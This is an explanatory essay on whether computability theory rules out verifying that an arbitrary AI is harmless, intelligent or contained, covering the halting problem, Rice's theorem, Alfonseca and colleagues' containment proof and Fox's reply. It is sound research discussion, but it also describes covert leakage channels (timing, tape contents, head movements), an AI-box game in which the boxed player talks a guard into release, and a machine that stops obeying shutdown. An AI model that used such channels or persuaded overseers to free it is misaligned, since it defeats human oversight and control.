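# Can It Be Decided Whether an Arbitrary AI Is Intelligent, Contained or Moral?

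## What does it mean to decide a property of every possible machine?

Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. It dates from the 1930s, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others showed that no general procedure can answer certain precise yes-or-no questions. A few researchers have since applied these results to AI safety. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argued that no program can tell for every possible AI system whether it will harm people, or for every possible machine whether it is superintelligent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) replied that the theorem behind the claim about intelligence does not cover every trait a machine can have, so it does not automatically follow that intelligence, containment or morality is impossible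 to decide.

The dispute is over a general verifier, a program that takes any machine's description, always stops, and correctly determines whether the machine has a given trait. Fox uses "trait" to mean any set of machines, such as the set of all intelligent machines. A checker that works only for the ten systems a company sells is not a general verifier, and neither is one that sometimes runs forever.

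### Machines, descriptions and functions

The machines in these theorems are Turing machines, which Turing described in 1936 as a model of a person calculating by rote with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol or a blank, and a head that scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules determines everything it does. Each rule specifies, for one state and one scanned symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine halts when it enters a special halting state, and its output is whatever is then on the tape.

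The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives two small examples. The first machine has only two states. In one state it writes a 0, moves right and switches to the other, where it writes a 1, moves right and switches back. On an empty tape it prints 010101... and never stops. The second machine adds two numbers. Each number is written as a block of 1s with one extra 1, so that zero has a mark, and a single 0 separates the blocks. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with a block of four 1s and a block of five. It erases the leftmost 1, replaces the 0 with a 1, returns to the left end and erases one more 1. This leaves eight 1s, which represent 7.

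Unlike a real computer, a Turing machine has unlimited memory and time. This idealisation strengthens results about what machines cannot do, because if no Turing machine can do a job, faster hardware or more memory will not make it possible.

A machine may halt on some inputs and run forever on others, so in general it computes a partial function, which gives an output for some inputs and none for the rest. Two machines compute the same function when they halt on the same inputs and give the same output for each, no matter how they get there. An adding machine that first counts to a billion computes the same function as one that starts adding at once. A programmer can always add more useless work of this kind, so infinitely many machines compute each computable function. Textbooks call this the padding lemma.

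A rule table is finite, so it can be written as a string of symbols. Turing used seven symbols (the letters A, C, D, L, R and N and a semicolon), then replaced them with the digits 1 to 7, which gave each machine a number. Another machine can take this description as input, and so can the machine it describes. A virus scanner, for example, is a program that takes other programs as input, and a user can also run it on its own file.

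Turing also showed how to build a universal machine. It takes a description of any machine and an input for that machine, and reproduces, step by step, what the described machine would do. An ordinary computer is the everyday version, since it runs whatever software its owner installs.

### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A yes-no question about a class of cases is decidable if some program answers it correctly for every case in finite time. The program may take longer than the age of the universe, as long as it eventually stops. "Is this number prime?" is decidable, and so is "Does this string describe a Turing machine?"

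Decidability is a property of a class of cases, and is trivial for a single case. Suppose the question is whether one particular machine halts on one particular input. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. The problem becomes difficult only when one program has to be right about every case.

The most famous question of this sort is whether a given program stops on a given input, which is called the halting problem. A universal machine can confirm every "yes" in finite time by running the program and printing "yes" if it stops. If the program never stops, the machine runs forever, and an observer can't tell at any point whether it will stop later, since a program that has run for a million steps may stop at the next step or never. A question is semi-decidable if some program confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run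 forever on a "no".

If a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable. A single program can run both confirming programs side by side, one step of each in turn. One of them must eventually stop, and its answer is correct. So if a question is semi-decidable but not decidable, no program can confirm all of its "no" cases.

### Why no program solves the halting problem

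The proof supposes that a halting tester exists and then uses it to write a program that it gets wrong.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the description of any program P and any input x, always stops, and correctly prints "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Write a new program D, whose input is the description of a program P. D first uses H to find out what P does when its input is its own description. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
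3. D is a perfectly ordinary program if H is one. It consists of H plus a couple of lines.
4. Now give D its own description as input. If D stops, it can only be because H printed "runs forever" about D on this very input, and H was wrong. If D runs forever, it can only be because H printed "halts", and H was wrong again.

H therefore fails on at least one case, which contradicts the assumption in step 1. This argument doesn't depend on how H works, so no program decides the halting problem.

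If someone offers a halting tester that is an actual program and always stops, anyone can build D from it and find out whether D halts by running the tester on D, because D does the opposite of what the tester answers. A programmer could even patch the tester to give the right answer for D. But the patched tester is a new program, and the same construction produces a new D that it gets wrong.

The halting problem in its modern form originated with the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Turing's 1936 machines were supposed to print the digits of a number forever, so he asked instead which machines keep printing and which get stuck. Most textbooks still credit Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects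 many such attributions.

### Reduction, with a password

A reduction uses the undecidability of the halting problem to prove that another problem is undecidable. It shows that a program deciding the other problem could be used to decide the halting problem.

Here is an example from Alfonseca and colleagues' list of undecidable questions: does a given program accept exactly one password? Suppose that a general verifier V answers this for every program. Someone now wants to know whether a program P halts on an input x. They write a program Q that does the following with whatever password a user types in:

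1. Run P on x, and ignore the result.
2. If the typed password is "heron", accept it. Otherwise reject it.

If P halts on x, then Q reaches its second line and accepts exactly one password. If P runs forever on x, then Q never gets past its first line and accepts no password. So V's answer about Q also settles whether P halts on x. Writing Q only requires copying text, which always finishes, and nobody has to run Q. Combining this copying step with V would give a program that decides the halting problem. No such program exists, so V does not exist either.

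The proof turns halting questions into password questions, a direction that is easy to get backwards. Turning password questions into halting questions would show only that password questions are no harder than halting questions, which is no evidence that deciding them is impossible. A competent engineer can still read a ten-line login script and establish that it accepts exactly one password, but V had to be right about every program, including those written with a hard halting question in the first line.

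### Rice's theorem

The password argument depends little on passwords, and Henry Gordon Rice published the general version in 1953. It concerns properties of functions, where a property is a set of partial functions that Turing machines can compute. To decide a property here means to take any machine's description and determine whether the function that machine computes has the property. As Fox states the result, a property is decidable if and only if it is trivial, meaning that every computable partial function has it or that none does.

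One half is immediate. If every function has the property, a program that always prints "yes" is a correct verifier, and if none has it, a program that always prints "no" will do. The other half is a reduction. Suppose that some functions have the property and some lack it, and that V decides it for every machine. Consider the empty function, which never gives an output on any input; a machine that loops forever computes it. Suppose first that the empty function lacks the property. Some other function has it, so pick a machine B that computes such a function. Given a program P and an input x, write a machine Q that does this with its input w:

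1. Run P on x, and ignore the result.
2. Run B on w, and output whatever B outputs.

If P halts on x, then Q computes the same function as B, which has the property. If P runs forever on x, then Q never outputs anything, so it computes the empty function, which lacks the property. V's answer about Q would therefore tell us whether P halts on x, and no program can decide that for every P and x. If the empty function has the property instead, the same argument works with a B whose function lacks it, except that V's answers have the opposite meaning.

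Fox's whole objection depends on the step in this proof where V must give Q the same verdict as B if P halts. The verdicts must match only because Q and B compute the same function and the property depends on nothing else. Q is still a different machine from B, with a longer rule table and more steps to run, since it has to work through P first. If V's verdict could depend on the length of the table or the number of steps, B might pass and Q might fail, and the proof would no longer work.

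Rice's theorem covers only the non-trivial traits that Fox calls semantic, meaning that all machines computing the same function share them. He calls other traits syntactic. Having exactly 100 states, for example, is a syntactic trait. It is non-trivial because some machines have it and others do not, yet a program can decide it for every machine by reading the rule table and counting. Fox uses this example, with any number in place of 100, to show that the theorem cannot apply to traits in general. Alfonseca and colleagues' version of the theorem, that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, is therefore false if taken literally.

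Rice's theorem does cover the property of never outputting the string "DELETE". Whether a program has this property depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs. The empty function has the property, and a function that always outputs "DELETE" lacks it. No general verifier for the property can therefore exist. This also follows from the halting problem. If a program Q runs P on x and then prints "DELETE", Q never outputs the string exactly when P never halts on x.

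The opposite property, that the program outputs "DELETE" on at least one input, is semi-decidable. A test can run the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If any input produces the string, this test will find it in finite time. No program can confirm every case in which the string never appears, because running such a program alongside the test would decide whether the string ever appears, which is undecidable.

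### Why AI programs fall under these results

The Church-Turing thesis is the usual link between a theorem about Turing machines and AI. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function for which there is an effective method. A method is effective if a person could carry it out with paper and pencil by following a finite list of exact instructions, without any insight, and reach the result in finitely many steps.

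The thesis has no generally accepted proof, because one side of it is an informal idea. Turing described its status as "something between a theorem and a definition". The evidence for it is still strong. Turing's machines and Church's quite different formalism define exactly the same functions, later proposals agreed with both, and no one has produced an accepted counterexample.

But all of this is about human clerks, and does not by itself establish what physical devices can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis treats the inference from clerks to devices as a fallacy. Devices need a separate claim, the physical Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute any function that some physical system can compute by its own evolution. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, also distinguishes the mathematical thesis from the physical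 one, and defends only a modest version of the physical thesis.

Fox argues for the physical thesis in three steps. Quantum mechanics, as far as anyone knows, underlies everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly, and speed does not matter to computability. The argument is reasonable but not a proof, and the encyclopedia entry lists the question as open. The entry describes an imaginary accelerating machine that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for the next, a quarter for the one after, and so completes infinitely many steps within two moments. It would solve the halting problem by writing 0 on an answer square, simulating the program in question, and changing the 0 to 1 if the program ever stops. After two moments the square would hold the right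 answer. István Németi and his colleagues have proposed computers that would use the slowing of time by gravity to similar effect, and they maintain that these conflict with no accepted scientific principle.

Settling this matters very little for present AI systems. A neural network of the present kind is a program on a digital computer, and a Turing machine can reproduce its calculations, with sensor readings and random numbers supplied as part of the input. The physical thesis matters more for the verifier. The theorems above show that no Turing machine can be a general verifier for the properties they cover, but the conclusion that no device of any sort could be one also requires the physical thesis.

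Fox packs these assumptions into what he calls the Machine Intelligence Hypothesis. He takes an intelligent machine to be a physical system that is on a par with humans in many, if not all, of their intellectual activities, and he assumes that it acts on the world only through the output of its program. Being physical, it computes a physically computable function, so by the physical thesis some Turing machine computes that function. He concludes that we may treat the program as a Turing machine, and writes

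IM ⊆ DTM,

where IM is the set of programs of intelligent machines and DTM the set of all (deterministic) Turing machines. The hypothesis is meant to hold for any definition of "intelligent", including one on which the set IM is empty.

The inclusion turns "is this machine intelligent?" into a question about membership in a set of Turing machines, which computability theory can handle, but it does not answer that question. A property that is undecidable over a large class of machines may be decidable over a smaller class inside it. For example, whether a machine ever halts is undecidable over all machines, but the question is trivial for machines whose rule tables never lead to a halting state, since none of them halts.

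### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of these results tend to run together three statements that differ in strength and need different support.

No verifier can answer every question about every machine. Such a verifier could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given machine halts, and no program can do that for all machines.

The theorems in this section do not rule out proofs about particular machines. For example, we can prove that the two-state machine that prints 010101 never halts, because its table contains no halting state. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the halting problem does not stop us from predicting whether some programs halt, only from doing so for every program. Fox makes the same point about Rice's theorem, using the example of NP, the class of yes-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes". No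 program can tell, for every machine, whether the function it computes answers a problem in NP, but computer scientists have proved that many individual problems belong to the class.

The claim that matters for AI safety is that no verifier works for one particular trait, such as being harmless or being intelligent. Whether this is true depends on the trait. No verifier can decide whether an arbitrary machine accepts exactly one password, but one can decide whether it has 100 states. To prove the claim for a new trait, one must either show that the trait depends only on the function computed, so that Rice's theorem applies, or build a reduction for that trait. Alfonseca and colleagues built a reduction for harm and relied on Rice's theorem for intelligence.

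## Why can no program decide whether an arbitrary machine will do harm?

The problem of confining an untrustworthy program is decades older than the proof about containing AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs another person's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson found many ways the program could leak the data. It could save the data in a file that its owner can read, or hide a few bits in the bill for its services. It could also work the computer harder at some moments than at others, so that a second program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in speed.

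Lampson wanted a method that would stop an arbitrary program from leaking, even if the program could no longer do its job. A crude rule achieves this by forbidding the program to keep anything in memory between uses or to call any other program. Lampson named this total isolation, judged it quite impractical, and spent the rest of the note on milder rules. He did not claim that anything here was undecidable. Confinement in his sense restricts a program while it runs, and whoever imposes it does not need to know what the program would otherwise have done.

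Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered a detector that examines any program before it runs and correctly determines whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. If such a detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects other programs if the answer is "not a virus", and does nothing if the answer is "virus". The detector would be wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist. The argument is the same as the halting proof, with infecting in place of stopping.

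Cohen granted that a suitable scheme can catch any particular virus. His example was a virus that marks infected files with 1234567 on the first line, which a modified run command can look for. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by changing the mark to 123456. Since perfect detection was impossible, Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses. Evans (2017) likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*.

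In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) extended the idea of confinement to AI by defining an "AI confinement problem". He proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it, and advised that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box. Alfonseca and colleagues start from that advice. They assume a perfect box in which experts can test the AI, and ask whether the experts could ever verify that the AI is harmless. They cite Yampolskiy, but not Lampson or Cohen. They had posted the same proof as a preprint in 2016, with an abstract that called containment impossible. The 2021 abstract says "total containment" instead.

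### The proof

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as one with a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output R(D). They split containment into two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D). It disables the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

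Both functions must finish for every R and D. The proof also needs a program called HaltHarm(T, I), whose input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine. HaltHarm has two lines:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and takes a finite time.

The harming problem is undecidable (Theorem 1). If Harm gave the right answer for every program and input, it could be used to decide the halting problem by applying it to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine only writes on its own tape. HaltHarm does harm only in its second line, which it reaches if and only if T halts on I. Harm would therefore return TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if it does not. No program can decide the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

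The proof of Theorem 1 is a direct reduction, built like the password example, and does not use Rice's theorem. Fox objects to using Rice's theorem for intelligence, so his objection does not affect this proof. He agrees that containment is undecidable if it depends only on a machine's outputs, though he prefers a definition that also covers how the machine computes them.

Theorem 1 is about a program with one particular input, whereas a general verifier has to judge a machine for all its inputs. To cover all inputs, we can write T and I into the text of HaltHarm and have the new program ignore its input. This program does harm on every input if T halts on I, and on no input otherwise. So there is no general verifier for the trait of never doing harm.

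### A search for an odd perfect number

A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and so is 28. Whether any odd number is perfect is a very old open question.

Let T be a machine that goes through the odd numbers in order, adds up the smaller divisors of each, and halts if the sum ever equals the number. The sum is too small at 15 (1 + 3 + 5 = 9) and too large at 945 (975), so T moves on both times. T needs no input, so I is blank, and a programmer can write T in a dozen lines.

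With this T, HaltHarm does harm if an odd perfect number exists, and otherwise searches forever without doing harm. A correct Harm would have to return TRUE or FALSE in finite time, which would settle whether an odd perfect number exists. This is hard because the inspector may not know whether the program will ever reach HarmHumans(), even with a complete understanding of that routine.

The example shows that judging harm can be as hard as mathematics. It does not prove that Harm is impossible, since a question about a single program is always trivially decidable. Theorem 1 must cover all machines T, because only then would Harm decide the halting problem.

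### Do the premises hold?

Alfonseca and colleagues assume a precise definition of "harm", which arguably nobody has, but their proof requires only that the definition count some routine as harmful and not count a bare calculation as harmful. Any definition that meets these two conditions gives the same result, however it treats insults, financial losses or small risks. A definition too vague to classify some runs doesn't make verification easier, because Harm then has no correct answer to return for those runs.

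A subtler difficulty is that whether an action is harmful can depend on the situation. Opening a valve can flood a village or water a field. In the proof, the input D is just the pair (T, I), which leaves no room to describe the valve's surroundings, so HarmHumans() has to be harmful whatever the world is like. This is only a matter of presentation, because T and I can be written into the program, leaving D free to describe a situation in which opening the valve certainly floods the village.

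The proof assumes that running T does no harm, however long it runs. This is true of an abstract Turing machine, but a real computer uses electricity, and a search that never ends would use it without limit. If this counts as harm, HaltHarm would be harmful whether or not T halts, and Harm could correctly return TRUE without revealing anything about T. The same is true if endless delay counts as harm, as it might for a program that dispatches ambulances. Excluding these effects seems a fair reading of "harm humans" for most purposes.

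To move from arbitrary programs to superintelligent ones, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes all the inputs such a machine can run, and that the language of R contains the operation HarmHumans() (Assumption 2). From this they conclude that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3).

Assumption 2 is plausible, but being able to run any program does not mean that a machine will follow one with a harmful act. A laptop can also run any program, given enough memory, and that does not tell us which programs it will run. A superintelligent program could be able to simulate every Turing machine and still never call HarmHumans() in its own code, even though its language has the command. If that command is the only way to do harm, the program is harmless on every input, and a checker built for it alone can always print FALSE.

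A better argument extends Corollary 3 to superintelligent machines. Suppose that at least one superintelligent program S does no harm in some situation. For any T and I, write a program that behaves like S but uses every second step to run T on I, and calls HarmHumans() if T halts. The new program is as clever as S at half the speed, so it presumably still counts as superintelligent. In that situation, it does harm if and only if T halts on I. Even a checker that only had to be right about superintelligent programs would therefore decide the halting problem. The argument assumes that a harmless superintelligent machine is possible, and it does not show that S itself cannot be checked.

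### What a control has to allow

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Without the last condition, a one-line control that disables every program would meet the definition, because it always finishes and never lets a harmful run through. The condition rules this control out because it also disables harmless runs. A control that allows every program fails because it lets harmful runs through.

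If a control always reached a decision and disabled exactly the harmful runs, anyone could compute Harm from its decisions, so Theorem 1 rules such a control out. But a control can meet either requirement alone. Lampson could solve his problem by total isolation because he did not require confined programs to keep working. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the AI equivalent, putting the machine in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), but object that people would then go without its benefits.

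If HarmHumans() is the only way to do harm, a less drastic control can read the text of each program and disable those that contain the command anywhere. This check always finishes and prevents all harm, and it allows a pocket calculator or a chess program to run. However, it also disables the search for an odd perfect number, which is a mistake if no such number exists.

Few people would mind that particular mistake, but they would mind a great deal if the control also disabled every AI system capable of useful work. Theorem 1 shows that any control which blocks all harm and always reaches a decision will block some harmless run, but not which runs these are or how much anyone would miss them. For AI safety, the more important question seems to be which of the programs people want to run would be blocked.

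### Confirming harm and confirming harmlessness

Harm is easier to establish than harmlessness. Suppose that harm is a recognisable event in the run, such as the call to HarmHumans(). A checker can simulate R on D one step at a time and print TRUE when the program reaches the call. It will do so after a finite time for every harmful run, so harm is semi-decidable. If the simulated program stops without making the call, the checker can print FALSE. It fails to answer only when the program runs forever without doing harm.

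Harmlessness is not semi-decidable, because if it were, the harming problem would be decidable. So every method of proving programs harmless misses some harmless ones, and a safety certificate requires such a proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues write that any solution to the harming problem must simulate R(D) in isolation. Their proof does not need this claim, which is false for many programs. For example, an inspector can read a program and clear it if it contains no harmful command. But simulation suggests a different kind of control, which puts the checker between the program and the world. The checker lets R run, monitors each step, and stops the program just before it calls HarmHumans(). This prevents the harmful act and leaves a harmless run undisturbed, even if it lasts forever.

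This does not contradict Corollary 3, because Control(R, D) has to decide whether to allow a run before it begins, and the watching control never makes that decision. Someone who runs the odd-perfect-number program under the watching control will be safe, but may never find out whether the program was harmless. The corollary rules out any method that correctly judges every program in advance, but it does not rule out every way of preventing harm.

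The watching control works so well only because HarmHumans() is a labelled command. An email that persuades a nurse to give the wrong dose looks much like any other email, and the harm happens later, in a hospital that the program's code does not describe. Some harms consist of something never happening. Suppose the harm is that a machine never again obeys an order to shut down, and that it will obey only after some program T has halted. To confirm the harm, an observer would have to confirm that T runs forever. No program can do that for every T, so harm defined this way is not even semi-decidable.

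### How the press reported it

Many readers learned of the result from a Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The institute of two co-authors, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, belongs to the Society. Under the headline, the release said that algorithms "cannot contain a harmful artificial intelligence" and that the team had shown a superintelligent AI to be "fundamentally impossible to control". Further down, it said more accurately that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

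The accurate statement is about a single algorithm that has to judge every case, while the headline is about whether people could control the machines at all. A harmful AI is also an odd example, because if harm is a recognisable event, a simulation can always identify the runs that cause it. Even Yampolskiy, who argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control advanced AI, grants that programmers can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code. The release also omitted the journal paper's remark that the practical consequence is, at best, an arbitrarily small error rate.

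Rahwan's explanation in the release is puzzling because it describes something that does not happen in the proof. He said that an algorithm commanding an AI not to destroy the world "could inadvertently halt its own operations", so that nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. A containment algorithm can print a message when it stops, but an observer cannot always find out whether an analysis that is still running will ever finish.

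News outlets mostly followed the press release. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) stayed fairly close to the theorem because its headline referred to algorithms. In the trade press, Technology Decisions ran *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021), with the answer "Scientists think not", and ProcessOnline ran *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021). IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute in Madrid, published much the same text under a milder headline, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*.

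Motherboard, the technology site of the magazine *Vice*, had already covered the 2016 preprint. It said that containing a superintelligence would require simulating it, which produces a paradox because the superintelligence already simulates everything else. The actual contradiction is simpler and involves no machine that simulates everything. But Motherboard also warned that the result was theoretical and no guarantee about the future, and it noted that programmers might still make an algorithm behave properly from the start.

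Manuel Alfonseca was less hopeful. He told Motherboard he thought nobody could guarantee that a superintelligent AI would be harmless, if one could exist at all. He may be right, but his theorem does not establish this. Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes between calling something "impossible" because of a mathematical proof from stated axioms and calling it "impossible" because "I can't see any way to do that". Alfonseca's proof is of the first kind, but his remark to Motherboard is closer to the second.

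## Does Rice's theorem cover every trait of a machine, or only its behaviour?

For intelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues relied on their loose version of Rice's theorem, which covers any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. They illustrated it with four questions: whether a machine accepts any string at all, whether it rejects any, whether it accepts exactly one, and whether two machines halt on the same inputs. The answers depend only on what the machines do with their inputs, so the loose wording is a problem only for other traits, those that also depend on how a machine works. Fox argues that intelligence and containment are both such traits.

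Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a machine computes, not how the machine computes it. It is often stated more loosely. The summary in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), for example, covers "any non-trivial property concerning the behaviour of Turing machines". In the everyday sense, behaviour includes stopping within ten steps on an empty tape, which some machines do and others don't. A program can decide this for every machine by running it for ten steps, so the theorem would be false if "behaviour" had its everyday meaning.

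### Traits that never split a machine class

Rice's theorem is about sets of functions, while traits are sets of machines. Fox sorts machines into classes to find out which traits the theorem covers. The machine class of M, written [M], contains every machine that computes the same function as M. For example, an adding machine and a copy that counts to a billion before adding belong to the same class.

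A trait is semantic if, whenever a machine M has it, every machine in [M] has it too. Any other trait is syntactic. "Gives the right sum for every pair of numbers" is semantic, and both adding machines have it. "Adds 3 and 4 within a thousand steps" is syntactic, because only one of them does.

The word "syntactic" can mislead, because it suggests something that anyone can read off the rule table, like the number of states. Fox's definition also includes running time, memory use and whatever the machine writes on its tape as it runs. Much of this is impossible to read off the table, so a syntactic trait may be decidable or undecidable.

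Fox's Theorem 3, which he calls Rice's theorem for traits, is that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable. The proof translates the trait into a property:

1. Let T be a non-trivial semantic trait, and let P be the set of functions that the machines in T compute.
2. If a machine is in T, its function is in P, by the definition of P.
3. If a machine's function is in P, then some machine in T computes the same function. T is semantic, so it contains the first machine too.
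4. A program that decides T would therefore decide P. Some machine is in T and some machine is not, so P is non-trivial, and Rice's theorem says that no program decides it.

Only step 3 uses the assumption that T is semantic. The step fails for the trait "has exactly 100 states", because a machine with 101 states may compute the same function as one with 100.

A short proof of Rice's theorem in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) makes it clearer why the theorem assumes that the trait is semantic. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, by which a program can obtain and use its own description. Suppose that V decides whether a machine has trait T, that machine B has T and that machine C lacks it. A program E can then run V on E's own description and behave like C if V prints "yes" and like B if V prints "no". If T is semantic, V's answer about E is wrong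 in both cases. If T is "has exactly 100 states", there is no contradiction, because E can compute the same function as C and still have 100 states.

### Combining traits, and making exceptions

People usually want a machine to have several traits at once. According to Fox's Proposition 6, joining finitely many non-trivial semantic traits with "and" or "or" gives another semantic trait, which is undecidable unless it is trivial. This holds because semantic traits never split a machine class, so combinations of them don't either. For example, "never outputs DELETE and halts on every input" is undecidable. The exception is needed because some combinations of undecidable traits are trivial. Every machine "never outputs DELETE, or outputs it on at least one input", so a program that always prints "yes" decides that trait.

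Fox concludes that a decidable list of requirements must include at least one about how the machine works. Adding such a requirement is not always enough to take a list outside Rice's theorem, so his footnote is not quite right that a single syntactic requirement makes a whole list joined by "and" syntactic. For example, a list could consist of "never outputs DELETE" and "never outputs DELETE, or has exactly 100 states". The second requirement is syntactic, since machines that output DELETE and behave identically can differ in whether they have 100 states. But a machine meets both requirements exactly when it never outputs DELETE, so the list as a whole is semantic and undecidable.

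Fox divides every trait T into a semantic part, the machines whose whole class lies in T, and a syntactic part, the remaining machines in T. By Theorem 8, T is undecidable if both parts are non-empty and the syntactic part is finite.

Suppose a company approves every program that never outputs DELETE, plus one clean-up tool that does output it. The approved set is syntactic, because slower copies of the tool compute the same function but are not approved. No program can decide which programs are approved. If one could, someone could patch it to answer "no" when given the tool's exact description. The patched program would then decide whether an arbitrary program never outputs DELETE, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. The same argument works for any finite list of approved tools.

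Fox's theorem covers only exceptions that add machines to a semantic trait. Suppose the company instead approves every program that never outputs DELETE, except one that it bans over a licence dispute. The syntactic part is now infinite, because it contains all the other programs in the banned program's class, so Theorem 8 does not apply directly. It does apply to the opposite trait, "is not approved", whose only exception is the banned program. Swapping a verifier's answers makes it a verifier for the opposite trait, so the approved set is also undecidable.

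### Can a syntactic trait be undecidable?

Fox's Proposition 4 is that some syntactic traits are undecidable, so the converse of Theorem 3 is false. The theorem would be much more useful if its converse were true. For contradiction, Fox assumes that for each number n, the trait of having exactly n states and halting on every input is decidable. He then takes a single program H that determines, given a machine, an input and a number n, whether the machine has n states and halts on that input. Since a program can count any machine's states and supply the right n, H would decide the halting problem.

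The conclusion of Proposition 4 is correct, but this proof has two gaps. The more serious one is that it moves from "decidable for each n" to one program that works for every n. If all machines use the same tape symbols, there are only finitely many rule tables with n states, ignoring the names of the states. Some program therefore contains a correct list of which of these machines halt on every input, and it decides Fox's trait for that n, even if nobody knows which program it is. So with a fixed set of symbols, the trait is decidable for each n, but no single program decides it for all n.

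Alfonseca and colleagues describe the same pattern in the busy beaver problem. A busy beaver is a machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves at least as many non-blank symbols as any other halting machine with the same number of states. For each n, some program can tell which n-state machines are busy beavers, but these programs must grow more complex without limit as n grows. The jump in output from five states to six gives some idea of why. One five-state machine writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and a six-state machine found in 2010 writes more than 10^18267.

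Fox's definition of a Turing machine allows extra tape symbols. If their number has no limit, there are infinitely many n-state machines, and a finite list can no longer cover them all. The trait may then be undecidable even for a fixed n, because extra symbols can replace extra states, but this would need a different proof.

The other gap, which is easier to repair, is that Fox's trait concerns halting on every input, while H's output concerns halting on a single input. Given a machine M and an input x, we can write a new machine that ignores its own input and runs M on x. This new machine halts on every input if and only if M halts on x. However, it has more states than M, so the repair again requires one program that works for different values of n.

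The trait of having an even number of states and halting on every input avoids both problems. It is a single trait, with no n to vary. It is syntactic, because adding an unused state to a machine that has the trait removes the trait without changing the function the machine computes. To show that the trait is undecidable, we can take any program P and input x, and write a machine Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x and then halts. If Q has an odd number of states, we add an unused one. Q then has the trait if and only if P halts on x, so a program that decided the trait would decide the halting problem. The company's approved set is also both syntactic and undecidable.

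The unused state trick works quite generally. Suppose a program can rewrite every machine to meet the syntactic half of a trait without changing what the machine computes. A verifier for the whole trait could then decide the semantic half by examining the rewritten machines. So if the semantic half is undecidable, the whole trait is too.

### Containment as a test case

Fox calls a string classified if it carries information that people don't want other agents to have, because it could be used to harm humanity. He calls a machine contained if it leaks no classified information, either in its outputs or while computing them.

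He includes the second condition because of a machine N, which can be built from an arbitrary machine M. N moves to the right of its input, writes a secret string on the tape, erases it, and then does what M would have done. It computes the same function as M and never outputs the secret, but anyone watching the tape can read it. A machine could also spell out a secret in binary through the left and right movements of its head. Lampson's program, which leaked data by varying how heavily it used the computer, is an older example of this kind of leak.

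If M is contained, N is a machine in the same class that is not contained, so containment is syntactic. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not apply and that whether containment is decidable remains open. Theorem 8 cannot settle the question either, for a reason Fox does not mention. The theorem requires a nonempty semantic part, but the semantic part of containment is empty, because every class has an uncontained machine like N and so no class lies wholly inside the set of contained machines.

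Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of Eliezer Yudkowsky's experiments from 2002. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box, and in three of five attempts he persuaded the person guarding it to let him out, using only text chat. These results are a good reason to distrust human guards, but they give little reason to think that no program can decide containment, because that question is about programs and would be the same if no guard could be persuaded.

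A direct reduction is more promising. For any Turing machine T and input I, write a machine K that ignores its own input and does the following:

1. Run T on I, in an encoding that reveals no classified information to anyone watching, whatever T does.
2. If T halts, output a classified string.

If T runs forever on I, then K outputs nothing and leaks nothing while running, so it is contained. If T halts on I, then K outputs a secret, so it is not contained. A general verifier for containment would therefore decide the halting problem. This argument doesn't use Rice's theorem, so it holds even though containment is syntactic.

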